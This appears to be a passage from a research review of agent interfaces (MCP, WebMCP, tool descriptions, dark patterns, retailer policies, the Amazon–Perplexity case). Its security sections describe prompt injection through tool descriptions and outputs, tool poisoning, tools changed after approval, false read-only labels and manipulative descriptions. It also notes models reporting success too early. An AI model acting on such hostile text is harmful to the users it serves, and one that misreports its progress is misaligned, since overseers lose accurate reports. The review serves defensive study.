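*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested a somewhat stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3Coder-30B. Agents had to fix bugs in software projects using six sets of tools with similar capabilities. The simplest set had only a command line. Others added plain tools for searching, viewing and editing files; a search that accepted ordinary language; or a notepad. Each model attempted 65 problems ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in total.

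Each model solved a similar share of problems with all six sets. The plain tools mainly made success more repeatable. With Qwen3Coder-30B, the estimated chance of solving a problem nine times in a row rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For the two stronger models, the gains over runs of five to nine attempts were between 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points. The notepad made little difference, presumably because models can already write down their reasoning without it.

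Newer models have overtaken Sonnet 4.5 too, so neither study rules out large effects in today's best models. Both studies also use environments much tidier than a typical company's software.

de Santana and Cortiz (2026), in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, tested the format of messages between cooperating agents rather than the format of tools. They used their MASTIF test system to run 300 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. The agents always had the same tools, but their messages were either plain, wrapped in MCP, or wrapped in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Plain messages did best overall when a model graded the answers. The experiment measures the overhead of wrapping messages for three small models and doesn't compare MCP tools with web pages.

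### What a list of tools costs

A model keeps nothing between requests, so most harnesses send the whole list of tools every time. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* reports that the coding agent Claude Code sent 27 built-in tool schemas with each request, even with no MCP server attached. Its requests began at about 22,000 tokens before anything about the task was added. If the schemas accounted for all of that, they would average about 800 tokens each, but the harness's other instructions probably take up part of it.

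In a task with 15 requests, the agent would send those 22,000 tokens 15 times, or 330,000 tokens in total. Caching makes this much cheaper. In these runs, the provider recognised 98% of the input from earlier requests. With a 90% discount on the recognised part, the bill would be

330,000 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 39,000

tokens at the full price. Caching doesn't free any space, however, because the model still has to read the whole list. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) argues that running out of space is a more serious problem than cost, since the descriptions compete with the model's reasoning and the tools' results.

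A long list of tools doesn't always make a task use more tokens, because good tools can reduce the number of requests. The researchers attached GitHub's MCP server, with 44 tools, to five harnesses. They compared 13 pairs of successful runs with the same harness and model, where one run used the server and the other used the command line. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. This range is too wide to show whether MCP generally uses more or fewer tokens.

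The number of tools can also affect which one the model chooses. OpenAI limits developers to 128 functions and suggests fewer than 20, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. Microsoft also cites a test in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%, but it expects newer models to handle them better. The number of tools probably doesn't predict accuracy well by itself, because adding a single tool can reduce accuracy if its description resembles that of the right one, as the drift experiment described earlier showed.

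Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found that most had four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256. Half of the 1,312 tools that the survey could call successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. A shop with a single well-described tool could also exceed that limit if the tool returned every past order in full.

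### Looking up tools and calling them from code

A harness can shorten the list by letting the agent look up tools when it needs them. Hermes did this with GitHub's server. It sent seven tool schemas per request, including one for a tool that finds and describes GitHub's operations and one for a tool that calls them by name. Successful MCP runs with Hermes used a median of 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for the four harnesses that sent all 44 descriptions.

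The researchers acknowledge that this threefold difference doesn't measure the benefit of looking tools up, because the harnesses differ in many other ways. Hermes used only 83,954 tokens with no MCP server, far fewer than three of the other four harnesses. To measure the benefit, someone would have to run the same harness with and without tool lookup. Looking tools up also takes extra calls, and the agent may not find the right tool if it searches for "cancel" and the shop's description says "void".

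Another approach is to let the model write code that calls the tools. Suppose a shopper wants to cancel every unpaid order. An agent could write this:

```
for order in list_orders(status="awaiting payment"):
    cancel_order(order["id"], "changed_mind")
```

Like a terminal agent's script, the code handles all the orders in one step, and the intermediate data doesn't have to pass through the model. But the model then doesn't look at each order before the code cancels it, so the shopper would want a preview.

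Xu and colleagues found that agents that acted by writing Python solved about as many bugs as those with only a command line, using 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. These agents were working on software, and Python replaced shell commands, so the reductions for a shop's MCP tools could be quite different.

### What real descriptions leave out

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models graded each description on how well it covered things like the tool's purpose, limitations and inputs. At least one flaw was found in 97.1% of the descriptions. The purpose was unclear in 56%, and about nine in ten failed to state the tool's limitations or explain when to use it. PayPal's official tool for creating an invoice, for example, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."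 Descriptions from official servers were not measurably better than those from volunteers' servers.

The 97.1% figure depends on a demanding standard, under which a description can count as flawed just because it has no good examples. Hasan and colleagues later removed the examples from improved descriptions and found no significant loss. Leaving out limitations, such as the rule that only unpaid orders can be cancelled, seems to matter more.

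Some descriptions are wrong as well as incomplete. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers with their code. They found 3,449 cases in which a description misstated what an input means and 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns. An agent has no reason to doubt a wrong explanation that seems plausible, whereas it can sometimes ask about a missing one.

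Repeated tool names are also common, though estimates depend on how they are counted. Wang and colleagues report them in 73% of cases. Microsoft found that 775 of the 12,643 tools in its survey, about 6%, shared a name with another. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. A shared name causes trouble only when both servers are connected to the same agent. Some harnesses avoid the problem by adding the server's name to each tool name, while others stop with an error. Prefixes don't help much with near-synonyms such as `websearch`, `search_web` and `web_search_agent`, because the model still has to guess which one suits the task.

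Error messages work as part of the description, since an agent often learns a rule by breaking it. Some are unhelpful, such as one academic search tool's advice to "retry with 0 or fewer IDs." Others aren't marked as errors. Microsoft's survey collected 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them reported errors in their text. The survey lacked the logins that many servers require, so failures were probably more frequent than in normal use. The missing marks are still a defect, because a harness that checks only the mark would record a failed cancellation as a success.

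These surveys cover only MCP, but developers often generate MCP servers automatically from OpenAPI files. The resulting tools will lack any explanation missing from those files.

### What happens after a rewrite

Hasan and colleagues also had a model rewrite the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks. The new versions stated each tool's purpose, limitations and inputs, and explained when to use it. The researchers ran the tools to collect examples of successful and failed calls.

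| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points. But for the first three models, the "before" figures come from an earlier paper, so changes in the setup may account for part of the difference. Qwen3-Next-80B was the only model that Hasan and colleagues ran with both versions of the descriptions, and it gained 5.6 points. It also used fewer steps on average, but about three-quarters of its tasks took more steps, so it is hard to say whether better descriptions generally make agents work longer.

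The effect also depended on the subject. After the rewrite, all four models did better on finance tasks, by 15 to 32.5 points, but in web search two did worse, one did better and one stayed the same. A stock-price tool from the finance group shows how wording can matter. Its original description said callers could use "start and end" instead of a fixed period, but didn't say what these inputs were called or how to write the dates. More text didn't always help, since GPT-4.1 did better on finance tasks with a short description containing only the purpose and guidance on use than with the full one.

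Microsoft cites a report from Anthropic that rewriting the descriptions of faulty MCP servers improved task completion time by 40%. Those tools were already known to cause problems, so a service with decent descriptions is unlikely to improve as much.

Wording has a stronger effect on which service a model picks. Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five MCP servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one description in each group. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so the model had to rely on the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from chance. For very short requests such as "Read file", the figure was 78%. A provider could therefore win business by describing its service more persuasively, whether or not the description is honest. Because the servers were equivalent, the experiment doesn't show that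 the choice led to better results.

### Advice for API developers

Gaikwad (2026), in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, collects much of the current advice in one place. It is an individual's Internet-Draft from June, with no official standing, and it expires on 1 January 2027. Its main recommendation is to replace prose that a model has to interpret with fields that it can act on. If an agent tries to cancel order 1042 after payment, for example, the shop could return:

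```
{ "status": 409,
  "code": "ORDER_ALREADY_PAID",
  "retryable": false,
  "detail": "Order 1042 is paid. Request a return instead." }
```

The agent then doesn't have to guess whether retrying might work. If a request has invalid inputs, the server should list them all at once instead of one per attempt.

Gaikwad also wants developers to document which states allow an operation and how a record moves between them. This would solve the planning problem that hypermedia had with order 1042. One sample shows an ordinary tool result with a `next_actions` field that names an operation the agent can use next, which is a small part of what hypermedia provides.

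The evidence for the different recommendations is uneven:

| Recommendation | Evidence from tests with agents |
|---|---|
| List every invalid input in an error | Fairly good. Lists of schema errors fixed most broken calls in the drift experiment, though not with every model. |
| State purpose, limits and inputs in the description | Moderate. Hasan and colleagues found gains for all four models, but only one comparison was properly controlled. |
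| Don't turn every endpoint into a separate tool | Mixed. Broader tools often did better, but small models struggled with a single general one. |
| Keep results short and split long lists into pages | Mostly indirect. Shorter results clearly save tokens, but the effect on success is less certain. |
| Name the next possible actions | Indirect. Filtering tools by the current state saved tokens without lowering success. |
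| Make changes safe to repeat, preview and undo | No direct test among these studies. |

The last recommendation still makes good practical sense. Suppose an agent places an order and the connection fails before the shop replies. The agent can't tell whether the order went through, and trying again might buy the goods twice. Gaikwad suggests that the agent send an idempotency key, a unique label that it reuses when it repeats a request. The shop recognises the label and returns the original order. Programmers have used this method for ordinary clients for years, and agents probably need it more, since they retry often and may change their plans halfway through. A benchmark in which connections never fail wouldn't measure this benefit.

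## Can an agent trust what a service says about itself?

When someone's agent uses a shop they don't control, it has to rely on what the shop says about each tool, because the model sees the tool's name, description and schema but not its code. The shop might describe `cancel_order` as giving a full refund when the code actually deducts a fee. A company that runs both the agent and the service can read the code and correct the description, but a shopper can't.

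Words meant only to describe a tool may also act as instructions, because the harness puts them in the same text as the shopper's request. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns in its security advice for agent developers that a model reads instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens.

### Honest mistakes

As Wang and colleagues' survey showed, some MCP descriptions don't match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, count a tool as inconsistent if

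Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Here Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is its set of side effects. Each has two versions, the one the description claims and the one the code produces. The two versions of the function must match exactly, but for side effects the description only has to include every one that occurs. In one example, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had good reasons for these side effects, but neither the model nor the user would know they occur.

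Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 MCP servers and used a language model to check whether each description matched its code. Because models tend to give the answer that a question's wording suggests, they asked once whether the two matched and once whether they differed, with a further round to settle conflicts. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the pairs. The most common kind was overclaiming, such as a description that offers to search local and cloud files when the code searches only local ones.

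That figure includes descriptions too vague to check, so it isn't a rate of false statements, and it doesn't separate outdated documentation from deliberate deception. A small fraction of the servers had most of the faulty tools, so an agent's risk depends heavily on which servers it uses.

### Descriptions written to be chosen

Wang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten descriptions suggested that wording can also lead agents to choose one service over its rivals. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools with identical functions and inputs, then edited one tool's description. They ran each of 258 requests with the tools in both orders, because position strongly affects which tool a model uses. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

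In the table, the first figure for each model is how often it correctly used the edited tool, and the second is how often it correctly used the original. A model could use both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim to be the best tool, with a request to use it | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
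| Google named as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Example of how to use the tool | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |

Of these additions, only the example could help a model make a correct call, but it influenced GPT-4.1 the least. Unsupported praise had a much larger effect on both models.

Across ten models, the rate of correct use was 81.8% for the tool edited to include assertive claims of this kind and 7.3% for the original. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratios may be quite different for current models. The tools were equivalent, so the user lost nothing. A shopper would lose money if an agent chose a more expensive shop because of its boastful description. This risk arises mainly when an agent can choose among several services, and much less once it is on the page for order 1042.

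### Hostile text

An attacker can use the same channel to give the model instructions. Chrome for Developers distinguishes hostile tool definitions from contaminated outputs, where an honest site returns text that someone else wrote, such as a customer's comment. Tool definitions give attackers an extra place to put hostile text, but contaminated output also affects agents that read web pages, because they see the same comment there.

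*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP and found that agents' plans were highly sensitive to tool names, descriptions, the read-only label and the timing of changes to tools. How often an agent acts on hostile text depends on its model, its harness and the attack, so these tests don't establish a general failure rate.

Approving a tool once gives limited protection. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, relays a warning that a tool can look safe when the user approves it and change a few days later. A harness could request approval again whenever a tool's description changes, but that wouldn't catch the cases discussed earlier, where the behaviour changes and the description doesn't.

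*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) identifies a related weakness in WebMCP. When a site switches views without loading a new page, tools from the old view can remain available. In the shop, a tool for cancelling "the order shown on this page" could remain after the shopper had moved to a different order. As part of its remedy, the paper proposes that the browser issue certificates of ownership, so that a script without the right one can't register or remove a tool. This would establish who supplied the tool, but the supplier's description could still be false.

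### Pages mislead agents too

Websites have long used dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices against their interest. A shop might add a warranty to the basket without asking, or hide the button for rejecting cookies. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review in which regulators found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

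Researchers built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They tested six web agents, all running GPT-4o, on 88 pairings of one task with one pattern, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs.

| Agent | Task done, deceived | Task done, not deceived | Task failed, deceived | Task failed, not deceived |
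|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 13.6% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 15.9% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.3% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 17.9% | 9.9% | 67.2% |

Agent-E and WebArena look resistant only because they failed so often. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings in which the weaker agents had failed without being deceived, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or given up before the pattern could take effect. No agent both finished the task and avoided the pattern in more than 22% of runs. The more capable agents tended to click through whatever stood between them and the goal, including offers they should have declined.

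In a small follow-up, instructions on how to avoid one particular pattern cut the average deception rate by only about a third, to 43%. Three agents all fell for patterns when they read the page as text, and adding vision made two of them more susceptible and one less so. These are old models, and newer ones may recognise more of the tricks. Still, the results give little reason to think that agents that perform tasks better are harder to deceive. With three of the agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher success rate than GPT-4o on clean pages but was also deceived more often, in 65.8% of runs compared with 51.3%.

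### The same trap in both interfaces

None of these experiments tests the same agent against the same manipulation both on a page and in a tool. The 41% for dark patterns and the 81.8% for promotional wording measure different things, so they don't show which interface is safer.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a security test platform for agents, includes a simulated shop with both ordinary pages and 27 MCP tools. These tools perform browser actions, such as opening pages, filling in forms and managing saved cards. An agent using them would still be dealing with the shop's pages, so comparing the tools with the pages would not test how much the agent trusts the shop's own tool descriptions.

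A test could compare two versions of the shop, one that adds the unwanted warranty to the basket on the page and one with an `add_to_basket` tool that includes it unless the caller declines. Tools would probably remove some dark patterns, since a data record has no pop-ups or oversized buttons. Patterns that obstruct the user had the highest success rate in Ersoy and colleagues' study, at 52.2%. But a tool can add an unwanted charge as easily as a page can, and can do it where the shopper isn't looking.

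### What a harness can check

Software can check a typed call more easily than a click, which helps protect the shopper. If the shopper has authorised the agent only to cancel order 1042, a harness can check the operation and order number in the agent's call against that permission. Vardanyan notes that a structured view of a page, such as the accessibility tree, also helps a harness enforce safety rules on the agent's actions.

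A schema also shows what information a service requests. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation to the group drafting the API, Huang (2025) compares a dress search that has fields for size and price with one that also has fields for age, pregnancy and location. An agent that has detailed information about the shopper might fill in every field, which would let the shop build a profile of an anonymous visitor. Because the fields have names, a harness can withhold the personal ones or ask the shopper first. The schema doesn't show what the shop will do with the answers.

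When operations are separate, each can have its own permission. A shopper might let an agent look up orders freely but require approval for each cancellation. Separate permissions aren't always enough, because a tool that is harmless alone, such as one for searching email, may be dangerous in combination. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on tool labels, describes how an attacker can steal data if the same session also includes hostile text and a way to send messages out. A harness would need a rule for the whole session, such as requiring approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read untrusted content.

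Chrome for Developers also suggests having a second model compare the planned call with the user's request, typically without seeing the untrusted content. This is practical for a call as short as `cancel_order`. A log of named operations and inputs is also much easier to review than a list of clicks. But the second model and the log cover only what the agent requested, and the server may have done something else. Reading the order again would catch some discrepancies, though the shop supplies that record too.

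For consequential actions, the remaining safeguard is to ask the shopper for approval, but a tool's name may not make clear what the shopper is approving. Huang gives the example of a tool called `finalizeCart`, which could either show the contents of the basket or complete the purchase. A shopper who approves it to see the total might buy everything in the basket. Huang notes that this isn't really a security problem, since nobody has to be malicious, but the site and the agent's maker could blame each other.

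### Why a read-only label is not a guarantee

Many confirmation systems rely on labels that the service supplies. In WebMCP, a site can set `readOnlyHint` to true to indicate that a tool reads data without changing anything. Under the draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, the browser copies this value from the site's registration, and no step compares it with the function that will run. That function can be any JavaScript, so a tool labeled read-only could still cancel an order.

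MCP has a similar label, and its developers argued about this problem from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The specification calls all such labels hints and requires clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. A client should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes and isn't safe to call repeatedly. For anything that needs a guarantee, MCP recommends network controls or sandboxing, which restricts what software can reach.

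Chrome's advice is less cautious. It tells agent developers to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. If an agent followed that rule without considering whether it trusted the site, a dishonest site could avoid a confirmation by marking a tool that makes changes as read-only.

An agent can safely believe a label from a service it doesn't know if the label only adds a check. In its separate advice to websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends two such labels, `consequentialHint` for actions such as booking travel or transferring money, and `untrustedContentHint` for results that contain other people's text. If either is false, the worst result is an unnecessary check. `readOnlyHint` removes a check, so it is useful only from a service the agent already has reason to trust.

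### The WebMCP draft's own position

WebMCP's own security document acknowledges that there is "no guarantee" that a tool's declared intent matches its behaviour. Jones (2025) quoted this on a W3C security mailing list and called for a separate layer to test the declared intent against the results. Jones warned that without one, an agent could start ordering goods with the user's credit card.

The specification has been slower to address the issue. According to Di Maio, the security section of the February 2026 draft contained only a to-do note linking to the separate document. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) shows that by its May meeting the group still had no draft of a formal threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. The group decided to seek early reviews from W3C's security and privacy groups.

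Participants at that meeting also found it hard to define a risky action. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it isn't, but sending a calendar invitation to other people falls in between. One participant argued that free text would not work for such labels because they are meant for the software around the model, which could withhold risky tools altogether.

The draft also includes a function that lets a page ask for the user's input while a tool is running. In the design discussed in May, the page itself shows the question, and the agent does not have to know. A dishonest shop could therefore put a dark pattern in its own confirmation box, and participants in the discussion worried that an abusive site could pester the user with requests. A confirmation that the browser writes from the call's name and inputs would be harder to manipulate, though it would still depend on the name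 the shop gave the operation.

The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, cites the lack of verification as a reason to oppose WebMCP. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team argues that sites should improve the HTML and accessibility labels that people and agents share. Sites write those labels themselves too, and a button marked "Cancel order" can run any code. But people also use that button and are likely to notice and complain if it does something else, while few shoppers will ever read a tool's description.

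## Will services publish such interfaces, and what if they do not?

A self-describing interface is only useful on services that have one. By late 2026, browser makers and AI companies were promoting WebMCP heavily, but there was little evidence of how many ordinary websites had adopted it. Some large services also refused outside agents, whichever interface the agents used.

### Support for WebMCP

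WebMCP grew out of a login problem. According to community notes published by W3C, MCP required a login standard, OAuth 2.1, that few companies' internal services had implemented. The developer Alex Nahas noticed that people are already logged in to these services in their browsers, so he built a Chrome extension that let web pages offer tools directly. Jason McGhee independently built something similar and called it WebMCP. In August 2025, staff at Microsoft and Google proposed a similar browser API, and McGhee has since deferred to that version.

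Late in 2026, support looked like this:

| Browser or app | State |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Public trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | Public trial |
| Brave | Experimental, in its assistant Leo |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses | Planned, off by default |
| Firefox and Safari | Position under discussion |

Most of these entries come from the Web Machine Learning Community Group's status table as it stood on 5 November. The table presents Safari more favorably than the objections from WebKit's developers would suggest. For Chrome, *Intent to Experiment*, the notice that announced the trial to browser developers, estimated that the trial would run until version 156 and that WebMCP would ship in version 157.

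Sources disagree about WebMCP's availability in Edge. The group's table lists version 150 as the start of the trial. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (September 2026) complained that Microsoft had co-written the specification and then "buried it behind a flag". Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, is the most recent and direct source. It gives version 159 as the minimum, with a flag for developers' own machines and an origin trial for live sites. An earlier registration page for the Edge trial showed an expiry date of 17 November. Microsoft may therefore have ended one trial and started another, which would explain the two version numbers.

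ChatGPT's support is further along. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* reports that an arrow appears in the app's address bar when a page has tools, and shows whether each tool reads or changes data. ChatGPT can pick a suitable tool by itself, but it asks the user to confirm purchases, deletions and messages. At the time of the article, the feature worked with only two GPT-5.6 models and not in Enterprise or Edu workspaces.

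*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) names Shopify and Cloudflare as companies putting WebMCP into live products. Their involvement could matter more than any single shop's, because Shopify supplies the software for many shops and could add the same tools to all of them. Both companies were also partners, along with Google Chrome and several web-hosting firms, in a WebMCP competition that OpenAI ran for developers in September.

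Developers who adopted WebMCP early have had to keep rewriting their code. Besides the move to `document.modelContext`, Nabors reports that the group removed two functions from the draft in March 2026 and replaced the one for unregistering tools a few weeks later. Google Chrome (2026) warns that complex sites will probably need refactoring or extra JavaScript. Nabors thinks the work is small for a site that already has well-labelled forms, since the developer only has to add a few attributes.

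### MCP servers and llms.txt

MCP is older and has many more visible implementations. The largest survey described earlier covered 10,831 MCP servers. One service can have several servers, and outside developers may have written all of them, so the figure doesn't show how many services welcome agents. It also doesn't show how many people use each server.

An `llms.txt` file, the plain-text page index mentioned earlier, takes much less work to publish, but it does nothing unless an AI system requests it. A count of sites with the file would therefore measure how many owners hope AI systems will read it. To find out whether AI systems do read it, an owner would have to check the server logs for requests, and even a request wouldn't show that the file had improved an answer.

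### What a shop gains and loses

A shop that earns its money from selling goods has a reason to help agents, because it makes the same sale whether a person or an agent fills in the form, and loses the sale if an agent gets stuck at checkout. Shopify's customers are merchants, so it benefits when their shops sell more. Nabors gives this as the reason Shopify has embraced agents while Amazon has resisted them.

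Amazon has more to lose. Nabors argues that retailers like Amazon want to control as much of the purchase as possible so that they can show advertisements and suggest further products. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle ignores both. Amazon itself objects on customers' behalf that agents bypass its personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The big platforms have also not settled how money will change hands when an agent does the buying, a question Bishop (2026) raises in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*.

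WebMCP offers site owners a partial compromise. Its tools run in the open page, which Google Chrome says keeps the site's brand and design intact. But a shopper who has delegated a purchase may not be watching the page, and advertisements are worth little if nobody sees them. A shop also can't use WebMCP to restrict agents to approved actions, because, according to Microsoft, it doesn't stop an agent from using the site's other controls.

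The costs and savings also fall on different parties. The savings nekuda measured would go to whoever pays for the model, while the shop pays its developers to write the tools and update them whenever the page changes. In return, the shop gets a higher chance that an agent's visit ends in a sale, but agents that used screenshots already succeeded in most attempts in nekuda's tests. So it makes sense that Google and OpenAI have campaigned for WebMCP harder than most retailers have.

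Retailers differ on whether to admit AI agents. According to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), Walmart admits approved agents within limits that the customer sets, while Amazon blocks outside agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) adds that shoppers are putting pressure on retailers that still resist agents. Outside retail, American Express told customers in November that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", in a notice quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

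### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent on Amazon's behalf on 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of intruding covertly into the store. Amazon sued within days. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order. Law360's summaries of the case also mention an accusation that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements.

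On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court's reasoning depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

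The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No later decision had settled the dispute by early December.

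Under the ruling, Amazon can still set conditions of use and block agents by technical means. On 20 September it started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, whose users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted. The ruling's reasoning also depends on how Comet works. An agent that runs a browser in its maker's data centre would contact Amazon's servers directly, and a court might rule differently in that case.

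A better interface would resolve only some of these complaints. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A machine interface with its own login could require an agent to identify itself and act with limited permissions, much as Walmart's approval scheme seems intended to do. But it wouldn't restore the advertisements or the personalised page, so a company mainly concerned about losing those would have little reason to build one.

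### Labels that sites already owe to disabled people

A site that publishes nothing for agents may still have screen-reader labels, which agents can read through the accessibility tree. Many countries require these labels by law on at least some websites. By adding them, a site's owner could help both disabled users and agents.

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, tested a broader set of improvements. They built two versions of one online shop with the same products, prices and checkout. The baseline version kept its product data inside JavaScript and labelled only some of its controls. The "agent-ready" version had more accessibility labels, and its buttons carried explicit product numbers and stock levels. It also published product data in separate files, dated its information and added evidence for its claims. Three models each attempted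 five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total, and two people graded the results.

The models fully completed 89.3% of runs on the agent-ready shop and 49.3% on the baseline. They also needed fewer steps, with an average of 6.49 instead of 9.31. The gains varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Baseline | Agent-ready |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check stock and use the basket | 73.3% | 96.7% |
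| Extract product details | 23.3% | 100% |
| Compare products | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Choose a product under several constraints | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Find a store policy | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, since each figure is based on only 30 runs. The two largest gains came on tasks that involve reading product data, which suggests that most of the improvement came from publishing the data and that the labels may have contributed little. The experiment can't confirm this, because the agent-ready shop had all the changes at once. A third version with only the better labels would have shown how much a site gains by meeting its existing duties to disabled users.

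The size of the overall gain also depends on how strict the grading is. If runs that achieved the main goal with some flaw count as successes, the success rate rises to 78% on the baseline and 91.3% on the agent-ready shop. So on the baseline, agents often found the right product but gave an incomplete answer. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, all well behind the leading models of late 2026, which might fill in more of the gaps themselves.

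Still, this is useful evidence for a shop that doesn't want to commit to a draft standard. The agent used the ordinary pages throughout, and the shop didn't have to register any tools. Google's advice to developers on agent-friendly sites, cited at the start, takes a similar approach.

### Turning a page into a script

When a site offers no tools, an agent can write its own. Microsoft Research tested this with a system called Webwright. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, give the model a terminal and let it control a browser by writing code, instead of having it choose one click at a time. The harness has only about 1,000 lines of code and works as follows:

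1. The harness sends the model the task and the results so far.
2. The model replies with a command, which may run a script that opens a browser, fills in a whole form and takes a screenshot.
3. The harness runs the command and returns the output, including any error messages. It condenses the history every 20 steps so that the model doesn't run out of space.
4. When the model thinks it has finished, it must run a final script in a fresh folder and judge the resulting logs and screenshots. If it judges that the script failed, it has to keep working.

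The fourth step is needed because models often reported success too early. The agent can also save the final script as a reusable command with inputs. For the example shop, the command might take an order number and a reason, open the order page and press "Cancel order". The user's agent would then have something much like the `cancel_order` tool that the shop never published.

Lu and colleagues tested Webwright on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. A language model judged the results. With a limit of 100 steps, they were:

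| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on all tasks | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Success on hard tasks | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Average steps | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Average cost per task | $2.37 | $6.09 |

On Odysseys, a set of 200 longer tasks that each span several websites, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% without it. The previous best result, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 44.5%. Besides having the model write scripts, Webwright makes it check its work and condenses its history, so the comparison shows that the harness as a whole is much better, but not how much of the gain comes from the scripts.

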